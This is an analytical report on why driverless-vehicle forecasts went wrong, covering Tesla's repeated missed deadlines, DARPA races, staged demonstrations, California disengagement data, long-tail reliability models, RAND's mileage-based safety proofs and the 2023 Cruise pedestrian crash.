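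The company had a working vehicle when Urmson spoke. In autumn 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through ordinary traffic in Austin, with no test driver or police escort. Waymo's *On the road with self-driving car user number one* (2016) calls this the world's first fully driverless ride on public roads. The public could not hail such a car until five years later, and then only in some Phoenix suburbs.

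Over that time, Waymo's promises shifted toward taxis but stayed ambitious. In May 2018 it announced that it would buy up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans, in addition to the Jaguars. Both figures were maximums rather than firm orders, so Waymo broke no contract by taking far fewer. But anyone who treated them as a forecast of the fleet would have overestimated it by a factor of more than twenty.

Baidu made a similar change, from cars for Chinese consumers to taxis in Chinese cities. Ford and General Motors had planned taxis from the start. Choosing an easier product therefore wasn't enough to keep a promise, but it did make success possible for the companies that kept going.

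A taxi company can keep its cars on streets it has mapped and send someone out when one gets stuck. A private buyer wants a car that can make any journey, so one that works only in one city is worth much less to him. Ehsan (2026) points out in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere* that a private buyer also bears the whole cost of a bad ride, while a fleet spreads the costs of cleaning, damage and recovery over many cars.

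The change of product matters when scoring the old forecasts. A 2015 forecast that driverless vehicles would be carrying the public by 2020 was nearly right, but the prediction that a teenager would never need a driving licence was wrong, even given Waymo's later success.

### Tesla's next year

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, repeatedly promised a car that could drive anywhere within a year or two. His dates are unusually easy to compare because he gave so many.

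| When Musk spoke | When he expected full self-driving | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | 2019 or 2020 | 5 to 6 years |
| June 2015 | June 2018 | 3 years |
| December 2015 | December 2017 | 2 years |
| April 2017 | 2019 | About 2 years |
| November 2018 | 2019 | Up to 13 months |
| April 2019 | 2020 | Up to 20 months |
| January 2021 | 2021 | Up to 11 months |
| April 2022 | 2022 | Up to 8 months |
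| May 2023 | 2023 | Up to 7 months |
| October 2024 | 2025, in Texas and California | Up to 14 months |
| December 2026 | 2027, everywhere | Up to 13 months |

The statements ranged from a driver being able to sleep at the wheel to software being safer than a person, but each described a car that no longer needed a human driver. *Tesla Autonomy Day* (Dennin) contains most of the earlier dates.

Musk missed five year-end deadlines in a row, from 2019 to 2023. His estimate of the remaining time stayed at about a year, though it should have shrunk as the event got closer if he was learning from the delays. If each deadline had independently had a 90% chance of being met, five straight misses would happen once in 100,000 tries. With a 20% chance each, they would happen about one time in three. The chances were not independent, because one unsolved problem could cause all five misses. Even so,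 anyone who heard "next year" in 2023 had good reason to put the odds far below what Musk's confidence suggested.

Musk knew the task was difficult. Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, quotes him as saying that "Demoware is easy; production software is hard", and that the world contains 8 billion unusual cases. He then estimated that thousands of people could finish the work in two years. Fortune (2016) reported that he repeated the two-year forecast the following June.

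In that interview, he also used "level 4" from the US road safety agency's scale, which stopped at 4, to mean a car that handles an entire trip by itself. A modern reader could mistake this for SAE's Level 4, which includes cars limited to a few streets. A taxi service confined to a small zone would therefore not fulfill the 2015 forecast.

In October 2016 Musk said that every new Tesla had the equipment for Level 5, according to Fehrenbacher (2016). He also promised that a Tesla would drive itself across America. Under the plan reported by Inverse, the car would leave a home in Los Angeles, drop its passenger in Times Square and park itself, without anyone touching anything, even to charge it. Tesla did not make the trip in 2017. In February 2018 Musk said the trip would happen within six months, and Tesla missed that deadline too.

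Tesla's claim about its cars' equipment has also failed. In January 2025 Musk conceded that Tesla would have to replace the computers in cars whose owners had bought the self-driving software, even though those computers were newer than the ones in the 2016 models.

His best-known forecast, of a million robotaxis, relied on that claim. Fortune (2019) reported that Tesla expected to have over a million cars with the right equipment by mid-2020 and to turn on the feature later that year. So Musk was mostly counting cars that Tesla had already sold or soon would, and assuming that one software update would turn them all into taxis. If the update wasn't ready, there would be almost no robotaxis, rather than 800,000 or 900,000. In January 2023, the roboticist Brooks (2023) put the number at "solidly zero".

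Investors also seem to have been sceptical, since Tesla's shares fell 3.9% on the day of the announcement. Some investors later sued over Musk's self-driving claims. Tesla's lawyers argued that his statements were "corporate puffery", and a US judge dismissed the case in 2024.

Musk often added that regulators might take longer than the engineers. In December 2015 he said they might need an extra year, and five or more in some places. That was a fair caveat, but regulatory delay does not explain the missed forecasts. Texas has allowed cars with no human driver since 2017, so Tesla could have run its taxis there as soon as the software was good enough.

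Tesla's taxi service finally opened to invited riders in Austin on 22 June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Some cars began running without that employee in January 2026. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the whole Austin fleet seemed to be running without one. By late November, Tesla was operating without supervisors on board in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, though most of its zones covered only a small part of each area. In the San Francisco Bay Area, every car still had a safety driver.

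Tesla's service is now driverless and growing fast. Its two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in Austin in September and in Dallas in November. But Tesla has continued to miss its target dates. In July 2025 Musk hoped the service would reach half the US population by the end of that year. In January 2026 he expected it to be in dozens of major cities by the end of 2026, but with less than a month left it serves eight areas.

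Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles in early December, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company did not say whether that total included supervised driving. It probably did, because Tesla had counted only about 3.3 million unsupervised miles by late October. Waymo had passed 200 million autonomous miles by August.

On 3 December 2026 Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's driverless system would work everywhere on Earth in 2027. trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026) reports that he again said regulators would decide when people could use it. Minutes later he was more cautious about selling Cybercabs to the public. Ehsan reports that Musk expects Tesla to keep the vast majority of them and thought it would be dangerous to give everyone the tools for recovering a stuck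 car remotely. The cars run only inside set areas.

A claim that software "works" in countries where it can't legally drive is nearly impossible to check. A better test for 2027 would be whether Tesla lets its cars drive unsupervised across all of Texas. Musk's record suggests it won't, although the software has improved a lot since 2023 and a forecaster shouldn't treat this year's promise as identical to the earlier ones. Musk also has a large personal stake in the outcome, because the pay package that shareholders approved in 2025 includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation, the same number he had promised for 2020.

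### Driverless trucks

Driverless trucks arrived about four and a half years after driverless taxis. Many engineers had expected trucks to come first, because highways have no pedestrians and few junctions.

Urmson left Google in 2016 and became chief executive of Aurora, which develops driverless trucks. In 2021 the company told investors that the trucks would enter commercial service in late 2023. It later moved the date to the end of 2024, and then to April 2025. Late that month a truck with nobody at the wheel began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston.

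Aurora was late, but its revisions are more encouraging than Tesla's. The first delayed the launch by about a year and the second by four months, and Aurora then met that date. The planned launch also became more specific over time, until it covered a single route in daylight and good weather. A new date is more credible when each delay is shorter than the last and the task is clearly defined.

A few weeks after the launch, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, which built the trucks. Aurora said this observer would not drive and the software remained fully responsible. If so, the trips still counted as driverless under SAE's definition, but Aurora no longer saved the cost of a person in the cab, which is much of the reason for automating a truck.

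Another developer, Kodiak, started a little earlier in an even simpler setting. In January 2025 it announced that it had delivered driverless trucks to a company that hauls sand on private roads in the oilfields of West Texas. The roads are rough but have little traffic and no general public.

Other truck developers had less success. TuSimple ran a truck with nobody aboard for about 80 miles on Arizona roads in December 2021, but left the US market within about two years. Waymo paused its truck programme in 2023 to focus on taxis.

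### The companies that left

Ford and Volkswagen backed Argo AI, which was supposed to supply the software for Ford's 2021 taxi. They closed it in October 2022 after spending $3.6 billion, according to Brooks. Argo had not simply failed technically, since five months earlier it had begun running cars without a driver in Miami and Austin. Ford decided that profitable driverless cars on a large scale were still a long way off and that the money would be better spent on driver assistance.

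Apple worked on a car for about ten years and cancelled it in February 2024. The company never announced the car or gave a public date, so it does not appear in lists of broken promises. Press reports put its internal target at 2025, then 2026, then 2028, and the plan changed from a fully self-driving car to one that needed a driver. If those reports are right, secrecy protected Apple's reputation but did not make its forecasts more accurate.

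Other companies sold or closed their projects. Rinehart attributes some of these exits to the pandemic, which pushed ride-hailing firms to cut costs. Uber gave up its self-driving unit in 2020, and Lyft gave up its own in 2021. General Motors stopped funding its taxi company, Cruise, in 2024, although Cruise had carried paying passengers in San Francisco.

Leaving out these exits and counting only the companies still operating in 2026 can make driverless cars seem just a few years late, even though Ford's promised taxi service never arrived. A forecast for one company has to include the chance that it will quit, while a forecast for the whole industry can come true as long as one company keeps going. In 2016 it would have been reasonable to be fairly confident that some company would run a public driverless taxi service by 2021, and much less confident that Ford would.

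### How analysts changed their forecasts

Analysts who forecast the spread of driverless cars were often as optimistic as the companies. In 2016 Business Insider, which sold research on the car industry, forecast 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, though Gizmodo Australia notes that this included cars that were not fully autonomous. Business Insider also predicted that cars able to make any trip without help would appear in 2019. In 2020 it suggested that total autonomy might be decades away.

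S&P Global Mobility, which sells forecasts to car makers and their suppliers, made a similar correction. In 2016 the company, then called IHS Automotive, expected almost 21 million autonomous vehicles to be sold in 2035. In September 2023 it forecast that fewer than 6% of cars and other light vehicles sold in 2035 would have any Level 4 function, even one that only parks the car. If total sales are about 90 million, that is at most 5.4 million vehicles, roughly a quarter of the earlier figure. The two forecasts define autonomy differently, so the comparison is rough, but the different definitions alone can't explain such a large drop. The company also ruled out Level 5 before 2035.

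The investment bank Goldman Sachs has made smaller cuts. It lowered its 2030 forecast for Level 4 cars from about 3.5% of new car sales to 2.5%, and for Level 3 cars from about 12% to at most 10%. It raised its 2027 forecast for cars that need a supervising driver from 24% of sales to 30%. The bank blames technology, regulation and business models for slow progress at the higher levels. The companies made the same shift toward less autonomy than people had expected, but in more cars.

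All of these forecasters have a commercial interest in driverless vehicles. Goldman Sachs earns money when investors trade, and its article suggests that faster adoption could lift the shares of chipmakers, ride-hailing firms and car makers. Research firms need customers who believe the market is worth studying. That gives them a reason to expect a large market eventually, even as they push back the date. Goldman Sachs cut its 2030 figures, but its less optimistic scenario still has cars at Level 3 or above making up close to 40% of sales in 2040.

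Analysts can also overcorrect. S&P Global Mobility published its forecast when confidence in the industry was low, and did not expect robotaxis to become widespread and broadly accessible within a decade. By October 2026, Waymo alone was operating in 15 major US cities. Those cities are still a small part of the country, but the forecast has seven years left to run and may be too pessimistic about robotaxis, even if it is right about private cars.

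## Why did successful demonstrations mislead forecasters?

Many of the people who set these dates had seen a vehicle drive itself, or at least a film of one. Their mistake was to treat the route it completed as typical of all driving, and then to assume that the remaining work would go as fast as recent improvements had.

A demonstration route is not typical if someone chose it because the vehicle could handle it. Forecasters can also be misled by the pace of past progress if the remaining problems differ from the ones engineers have already solved. For example, rapid progress on empty desert trails is little help in predicting how long vehicles will take to cope with pedestrians.

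### Routes chosen to suit the robot

Researchers often have good reasons to pick an easy route. A team testing a new sensor, for example, learns little from a robot stuck in a ditch. But the robot's speed on an easy route becomes misleading when other people quote it as if it applied to any ground.

The off-road routes for DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle left out obstacles too small for it to detect. According to the National Research Council, engineers in the two programmes that followed, Demo II and Demo III, also picked obstacles that their vehicles could detect, and they tuned the vehicles to perform well in scripted military missions.

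Demo II, which ran from 1992 to 1998, fitted military trucks with pairs of cameras for estimating distance. A truck had to drive slowly enough to detect obstacles in time to avoid them, so its safe speed depended on their size.

| Height of obstacle | Distance at which the truck detected it | Speed this allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 6 m | 5 km/h |
| 40 cm | 10 m | 13 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 40 m | 32 km/h |

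The truck reached 32 km/h in runs where the only obstacles were 1.5-metre fake rocks made of foam. A headline reporting that speed would have been accurate, but the same truck could manage less than a sixth of it among rocks 20 cm high, and it could not reliably detect anything smaller.

Small changes in the scenery also caused trouble. One of the programme's neural networks had learned to follow a road with tall grass on both sides, and had difficulty after the grass was cut and turned brown. By the end of Demo II, nobody had demonstrated the system in wet weather or smoke, and night driving was still experimental.

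*Roadmaps to the Future*, the chapter on schedules in the 2002 National Academies Press study, warned that technology can look fairly advanced in good weather, on known ground, with the difficult obstacles removed and no enemy interfering. To correct for this, it rated the same technology much lower for battle, which is largely why its forecast dates were later than the field demonstrations suggested.

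### The DARPA challenges

DARPA's prize races were a tougher test because the agency, not the builders, chose the course. It held three, partly to help meet Congress's goal for unmanned combat vehicles.

| | March 2004 | October 2005 | November 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 142 miles of desert | 132 miles of desert | 60 miles of streets on a former air base |
| Applicants | 106 | 195 | 89 |
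| Starters | 15 | 23 | 11 |
| Finishers | None | 5, of which 4 met the 10-hour limit | 6 |
| Best result | About 7 miles | 6 hours 53 minutes | Just over 4 hours |
| Left out | Traffic, pedestrians, rain and snow | Traffic, pedestrians, rain and snow, night driving | Pedestrians, traffic lights, roadworks, rain and snow |

The first race looked like a disaster. One robot hit a fence, and another went into reverse after reaching some sagebrush. Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm went furthest before taking a hairpin bend too fast. Scientific American reported that Sandstorm carried more detailed and carefully prepared route instructions than any other robot.

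Failed demonstrations can mislead forecasters too. When no vehicle finished the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, many people concluded that the technology was nowhere near ready. Urmson, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic*, argue that the race was a technical success because the leading robots held speeds never demonstrated before. They built Carnegie Mellon's later robots and so had a stake in that view, but the next race supported it. Five vehicles finished a course of similar length nineteen months later.

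For the 2005 race, DARPA closed the area to the teams in July and revealed the route only two hours before the start, which made it nearly impossible to tune a robot to the course. In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) wrote that the finishers "demonstrate conclusively" that autonomous vehicles can cross rugged terrain at distances and speeds useful to the military.

The evidence shows only that five of 23 vehicles crossed one desert route once. DARPA had set a speed for each section, started the vehicles five minutes apart and sent a crew with a remote stop switch behind each one. There was no other traffic. DARPA made TerraMax, a huge truck, wait overnight so that the crew following it would be safe. The report used the word "conclusively" before adding that working safely around people in cities "remains a challenge".

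In 2007 DARPA added traffic to its competition for driverless vehicles. According to DARPA, the vehicles had to merge, pass, park and negotiate junctions, and only 35 of the 89 teams that applied were invited to try to qualify. The 11 finalists shared the streets with about three dozen ordinary cars. Six finished, which DARPA called "an astounding feat", and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won.

The DARPA Urban Challenge was a successful demonstration, but its course was easier than the word "urban" suggests. SPIE's *DARPA challenge video* describes a closed course in a deserted residential neighbourhood. There were no pedestrians or cyclists, and DARPA gave every team a detailed map of the roads. Robots from Cornell and MIT collided at low speed and both still finished, so completing the course did not require faultless driving.

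### From the races to the forecasts

One of DARPA's stated goals for the 2005 race was a demonstration that could "shift perceptions" among engineers and soldiers. The agency later reported receiving many proposals from people who had never worked with it before. Urmson and colleagues write that the race changed what people thought mobile robots could do.

Investment followed the demonstrations by way of Google. Rinehart writes that members of Stanford's team joined the company in 2009, and that news of its driverless cars the following year set off a rush among its rivals. By 2016 the World Economic Forum expected driverless vehicles to produce $3.1 trillion in societal benefits by 2021. The Guardian predicted that its readers would be permanent back-seat drivers by 2020. One estimate put total investment at $160 billion or more by late 2022.

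This sequence doesn't show how much of the money was due to the races. Google's reputation and its rivals' fear of being left behind probably mattered too. But *Toward Robotic Cars*, an article by Sebastian Thrun, who led Stanford's team, shows how the races could lead an expert to argue for investment. Thrun called the contests far simpler than everyday driving and the vehicles "far too unreliable for practical use". He noted that no race had tested how vehicles handled roadworks or newly altered lanes. He also thought it "pretty obvious" that the main elements of autonomous driving were in place, and he urged massive investment.

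Both parts of the article were reasonable, but a reader who remembered only the second would have expected robotic cars much too soon. Roadworks in particular have remained difficult. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the state blocked the cars after they drove through construction zones.

### Tesla's 2016 video

In October 2016, the month Musk promised a hands-free drive across America, Tesla released a film of a Model X driving from a house in Menlo Park to the company's headquarters in Palo Alto. A caption said the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and was doing nothing. Musk wrote that the car had driven with "no human input at all" and then found a parking space. Rinehart, who had long doubted such forecasts, recalls that the film seemed to prove people like him wrong.

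In July 2022, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, Ashok Elluswamy, testified in a lawsuit over a fatal crash and described how the company had made a video promoting self-driving. According to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, Tesla had chosen the route beforehand and mapped it in three dimensions. Drivers had to take over during test runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself. The system that customers could buy at the time could not do what the video showed.

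Elluswamy said the team wanted to portray "what was possible to build into the system". That is a legitimate purpose for a prototype, and Tesla did run unsupervised cars about nine years later. But viewers had no way of knowing that purpose. The Drive's *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video* notes that the opening caption was in the present tense, although Musk had reportedly told staff that the publicity would be about what the car could do in the future.

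The film's most misleading omission was that the route had been mapped in advance. Mapping removes much of the difficulty of driving somewhere new, so the film was weak evidence for Tesla's promise of a car that could go anywhere.

### Why disengagement counts could not rank companies

A long series of test drives should be more informative than one film, and California seemed to provide such a record. From 2014 its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing autonomous cars to report disengagements, the occasions when the self-driving system switched off or the safety driver took over. Journalists and investors divided the miles driven by the number of disengagements and compared the results.

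For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) reported 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo, 12,221 for Cruise, about 1,700 for Zoox and 118 for Apple. A ranking by disengagement rate alone would have put Tesla first, because the single drive it reported, 12 miles around its headquarters, had no disengagements.

Even with Tesla excluded, the companies' figures were not directly comparable. Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and Zoox also drove in easier suburbs. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) notes that the reports leave out private roads, other states, simulation and services that already have deployment permits. A company could therefore keep its riskiest testing out of the figures by doing it in Arizona.

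The number of disengagements also depends on the test driver, so a cautious company that tells its drivers to take over early will look worse than a reckless one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that disengagements may also fall because drivers come to trust the car, even if the system hasn't changed. Urmson, by then running Aurora, said that judging a company by its disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive" and puts pressure on its test drivers.

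*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to using data for a purpose it wasn't designed for. A regulator can learn something from a company's list of disengagements and the reasons for them. But comparing two companies' safety requires an event that reflects safety, a similar opportunity for it to occur, similar roads and the same rules for recording it. California's reports guaranteed none of these.

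The companies had an obvious motive for attacking a measure that might embarrass them, and Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, called some of their objections "disingenuous". But Waymo and Cruise rejected it despite being at the top of the table, which makes their criticism more believable. The figures still had some value, since the hundredfold gap between Waymo and Apple probably reflected a real difference in ability. The 8% gap between Waymo and Cruise, however, meant almost nothing, and did not indicate that General Motors would stop funding Cruise within five years while Waymo kept growing.

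The counts were just as unreliable for projecting one company's progress. Government Technology's *Self-Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers Thousands of Times* reports that Google went from 785 miles per disengagement in late 2014 to 5,318 a year later, almost a sevenfold improvement. At the same yearly rate of improvement, the figure would have reached about 11 million miles by late 2019. Waymo reported 13,219 for that year. The earlier numbers cover only one type of disengagement, but that can hardly explain a more than 800-fold difference.

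California has now dropped the measure. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Under rules announced in April 2026, companies instead report system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, along with the miles they drive (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). These events are closer to what passengers care about, but a fair ranking of companies would still have to account for where each one drives.

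### What the demonstrations got right

Forecasters should not have ignored the races, because the people and methods that succeeded in 2007 went on to produce working services. Urmson, who helped build Boss, later led Google's project and then Aurora. Dmitri Dolgov, who co-wrote *The Stanford Entry in the Urban Challenge* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008), later became co-chief executive of Waymo.

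Some of the technology carried over almost directly. Stanford's 2007 car, Junior, compared its laser scans with a stored map, which cut the error in its position from about a metre to a few centimetres. Waymo's taxis still use this method. Both Junior and Boss relied on a spinning laser scanner with 64 beams, a design that a small entrant, Team DAD, had brought to the 2005 race. The design was one of the most important inventions at that race, but the finishing order didn't reflect this, because Team DAD's own vehicle stopped after 26 miles and came twelfth.

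DARPA also found that short tests predicted performance in longer ones. Before the 2005 race, its staff visited 118 teams and watched each vehicle make three runs over a standard course of about 200 metres. The scores were a good predictor of later performance in the desert. DARPA was evaluating its own selection method, but the result is plausible because both courses required vehicles to stay on the route, avoid obstacles and take bends at a sensible speed.

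The races were therefore good evidence that driverless cars were possible and fairly good evidence about which methods to back, but poor evidence about when the cars would enter service. The robots' best distance rose from 7 miles to 132 in 19 months, yet almost 13 years passed between the 2007 race and Waymo's first driverless service for the general public.

### What a demonstration must disclose

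A forecaster can learn much more from a demonstration if they know who chose the route, how many attempts the team made, what the conditions were and what help the vehicle had.

| Demonstration | Who chose the route | Attempts | Conditions | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle off road, 1987–88 | The programme | Completed about 75% of runs | Dry daylight, no small obstacles | Software tuned by hand |
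| DARPA race, 2005 | DARPA, in secret | One each; 5 of 23 finished | Desert in daylight, no traffic | Route data and speed limits |
| DARPA race, 2007 | DARPA | One each; 6 of 11 finished | Closed streets with traffic, no pedestrians | Detailed road map |
| Tesla film, 2016 | Tesla | Several, number not published | One route on public roads | Map made in advance, not disclosed |

Most viewers underestimate how much a successful demonstration can depend on the number of attempts. If a car fails nine times out of ten, its makers still have an 88% chance of filming at least one perfect run in 20 independent attempts, and they will publish that run. The qualifying trials for the 2005 race showed the same effect in real vehicles. Of 43 teams, 23 completed the test course at least once, but only five completed it on all three runs. A film of each team's best run would have made more than half of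 the teams look ready.

A demonstration's conditions should match the ones in the forecast. A dry daytime run can support a forecast about a service that operates only on dry days, as Aurora's first truck route did, but not one about driving in any weather. Any help the vehicle receives should also match. Using a detailed map is fine if the company plans to map every city it serves, but it seriously weakens the evidence if the company is promising a car that needs no map.

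When companies leave some of these questions unanswered, as they often do, forecasters can reasonably assume the less flattering answer, because a team whose car had succeeded on its first attempt, on a route chosen by an outsider, would have good reason to say so.

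## Why does high reliability take so long to reach and to prove?

The five vehicles that finished DARPA's 2005 desert race drove about 660 miles between them. American drivers travel about 1.3 million miles for each reported injury and 92 million miles for each death. No demonstration is long enough to show whether a driverless car can match those rates, and a car that drives perfectly for a month may still be far more dangerous than an ordinary driver.

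Developers therefore have two slow jobs left after a successful demonstration. They have to find the rare situations in which the car fails and collect enough miles to prove that failures have become rare.

### Finding the rare situations

Engineers use "long tail" to mean the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. *Autonomy 2.0* (Jain, Del Pero and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of road closures, accidents and other road users breaking the rules.

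A simple model shows why rare hazards take so long to find. In the model, the kinds of hazard are ranked from most common to rarest, and a car meets the k-th kind c/k^a times per mile, where c is the rate for the most common kind and a is a number above 1. If a is 2, the tenth kind is a hundred times rarer than the first.

Over n miles, a fleet should meet the k-th kind about cn/k^a times. That comes to at least one meeting for every kind up to number K, where

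K = (cn)^(1/a).

The fleet has probably met most kinds up to K and few of those beyond it. Adding up the rates of all the kinds beyond K gives the rate at which the fleet still runs into something new:

c/(K+1)^a + c/(K+2)^a + … ≈ c / ((a − 1) × K^(a−1)).

Substituting the value of K shows that this rate falls in proportion to n^(−(1 − 1/a)). The overall rate of hazards stays the same, so the share of hazards that are new falls just as fast.

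With a = 2, the share falls as one over the square root of the miles driven. Suppose the most common hazard occurs once every 1,000 miles. After a million miles, K is about 32 and the fleet meets a new kind of hazard roughly every 32,000 miles. Driving a hundred times as far, to 100 million miles, raises K to about 316 and makes new kinds of hazard ten times rarer, at roughly one every 316,000 miles.

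| Value of a | Share of hazards that are new falls as | Extra driving for a tenfold drop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 1,000 times the miles |
| 2 | n^(−1/2) | 100 times |
| 3 | n^(−2/3) | About 32 times |
| Very large | Nearly n^(−1) | Little more than 10 times |

The model is too optimistic in assuming that engineers fix each hazard as soon as a car encounters it and that the fix lasts. It is also too pessimistic, because a car can often get through an unfamiliar situation by slowing down.

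### What each extra nine costs

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, one that works 99.9% of the time has three, and adding a nine means removing nine-tenths of the remaining failures. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI team, calls this work the "march of nines" and thinks each nine takes about the same amount of effort.

That picture and the long-tail model can both be true, though it sounds far more hopeful, because one measures effort and the other measures miles. Going from two nines to five would take three equal amounts of work in the first, and a million times as many miles in the second with a = 2. If a fleet's total mileage grows tenfold every year, it reaches the hundredfold increase needed for each new nine in two years, so the fleet gains a nine every two years for as long as that growth continues. Better tools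 can also help engineers learn more from each mile.

There is little evidence for either picture. Estimating *a* would require a count of how often cars meet each kind of hazard for the first time, which companies don't normally publish. California's disengagement counts are unreliable, but they weakly suggest a slowdown. Google's miles per disengagement improved by about 0.8 of a nine in the year to late 2015, then by only 0.4 over the next four years.

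Waymo's crash figures fit neither picture well. In 2025 Waymo reported that, over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had. By June 2026 they had driven almost five times as far, and the reduction was 93%. Under the square-root rule, the remaining crash rate would have fallen by more than half.

One likely reason is that the company kept using its improvements to take on harder driving, in new cities and more traffic. Another is that no software can prevent every crash that other people cause. Both help explain why the final gains in reliability take so long, but neither is good enough for calculating a launch date.

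### How many miles a proof needs

Proving reliability is a separate problem, and it would take a long time even if the engineers had already fixed everything.

Suppose a car has a chance f of failing in any given mile. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − f)^n, which is very close to e^(−fn) when f is small. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below f, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a car with rate f would manage it only 5% of the time:

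e^(−fn) = 0.05, so fn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/f.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance autonomous vehicles would have to drive without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

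If one person dies during the test, the tester needs to drive farther, about 435 million miles by the same kind of calculation, to claim the same rate with the same confidence.

Even 275 million miles would show only that the car is probably no worse than a human driver. Measuring the rate precisely, or proving a modest improvement, takes far more driving.

| What the miles must establish, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
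|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The bottom row is for a test with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. If a 50% chance is enough, the figure for deaths drops to 5 billion miles.

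These numbers are large because chance makes small differences hard to see. If H is the human rate and A is the improvement as a fraction, the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for the bottom row simplifies to

n ≈ 6.2 × (1 − A) / (A² × H).

Because A is squared, proving an improvement half as large takes roughly four times as many miles. Proving that a car is 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years of driving by the 100-car fleet. Improvements are also much easier to prove for common events, such as injuries, than for rare ones.

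Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them. They recommended simulation, tests of chosen scenarios, pilot services and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. A forecaster who inferred that driverless cars would take centuries to arrive, which Kalra and Paddock did not predict, would have been badly wrong. Waymo opened to the public in October 2020, and its system did not reach 100 million miles until July 2025, according to NHTSA (2025), the US road safety agency.

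The formulas also assume that the car stays the same throughout the test. But developers change their software every few weeks or months, and miles driven on an old release are weaker evidence about a new one. If only miles on the current release counted, no company would finish the test before its software changed again.

### One crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, and the taxi hit her too. Cruise called the second collision unavoidable.

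The taxi stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over. The car dragged the woman, who was pinned underneath, about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The engineering consultancy Exponent later found several errors behind that last movement. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the car did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the vehicle had hit her, and calculated its own position incorrectly. Without these errors, it might have made an emergency stop and remained there.

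Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a car that blocks a lane can cause another crash. It was dangerous here because another driver's car had thrown a woman in front of the taxi, she ended up underneath it, and the software lost track of her. Suppose someone is thrown into a robotaxi's lane once in 50 million miles, and one time in ten the person ends up where the car can't locate them. That combination would occur once in 500 million miles on average, so a fleet could easily drive 275 million miles without encountering it.

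The crash was partly bad luck, but any collision that left someone under the car might have exposed the same weakness, and engineers could have staged one with a dummy. Although this is easy to say afterwards, it is the best argument for deliberately testing dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to happen.

Cruise made things worse by how it reported the crash. Fortune found that early on, Cruise told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but left out that it had dragged her. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for its public service, effective immediately (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). KQED reported that the department was concerned about safety and about Cruise's failure to disclose full details.

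Cruise then stopped operating everywhere. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the Justice Department investigated the company, which dismissed nine executives and lost 24% of its workforce. In January 2024, Cruise offered to settle a separate case before the state's utilities commission, according to its filing (Cruise, 2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the service.

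The crash was only one reason Cruise closed. The company was also expensive to run, and it might have kept its permits if it had been more open about the crash. But a forecast based on Cruise's average crash rate in September 2023 would have missed the danger, because a company's survival can depend on its worst event and on how its managers respond.

### Waymo's safety record

Waymo has come much closer to the RAND figures than anyone else. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, just short of RAND's 275 million. They had driven about 50 million of those miles since March, so they must have passed 275 million within weeks. At the same pace, driving 11 billion miles would take about 55 years.

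The RAND test requires 275 million miles without a death, so reaching that mileage is not enough to pass. Waymo does not publish deaths separately because it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for a taxi in Phoenix because it includes motorcycles, lorries and fast rural roads.

Waymo has much better evidence about injuries. It compares the number of crashes it must report to NHTSA with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

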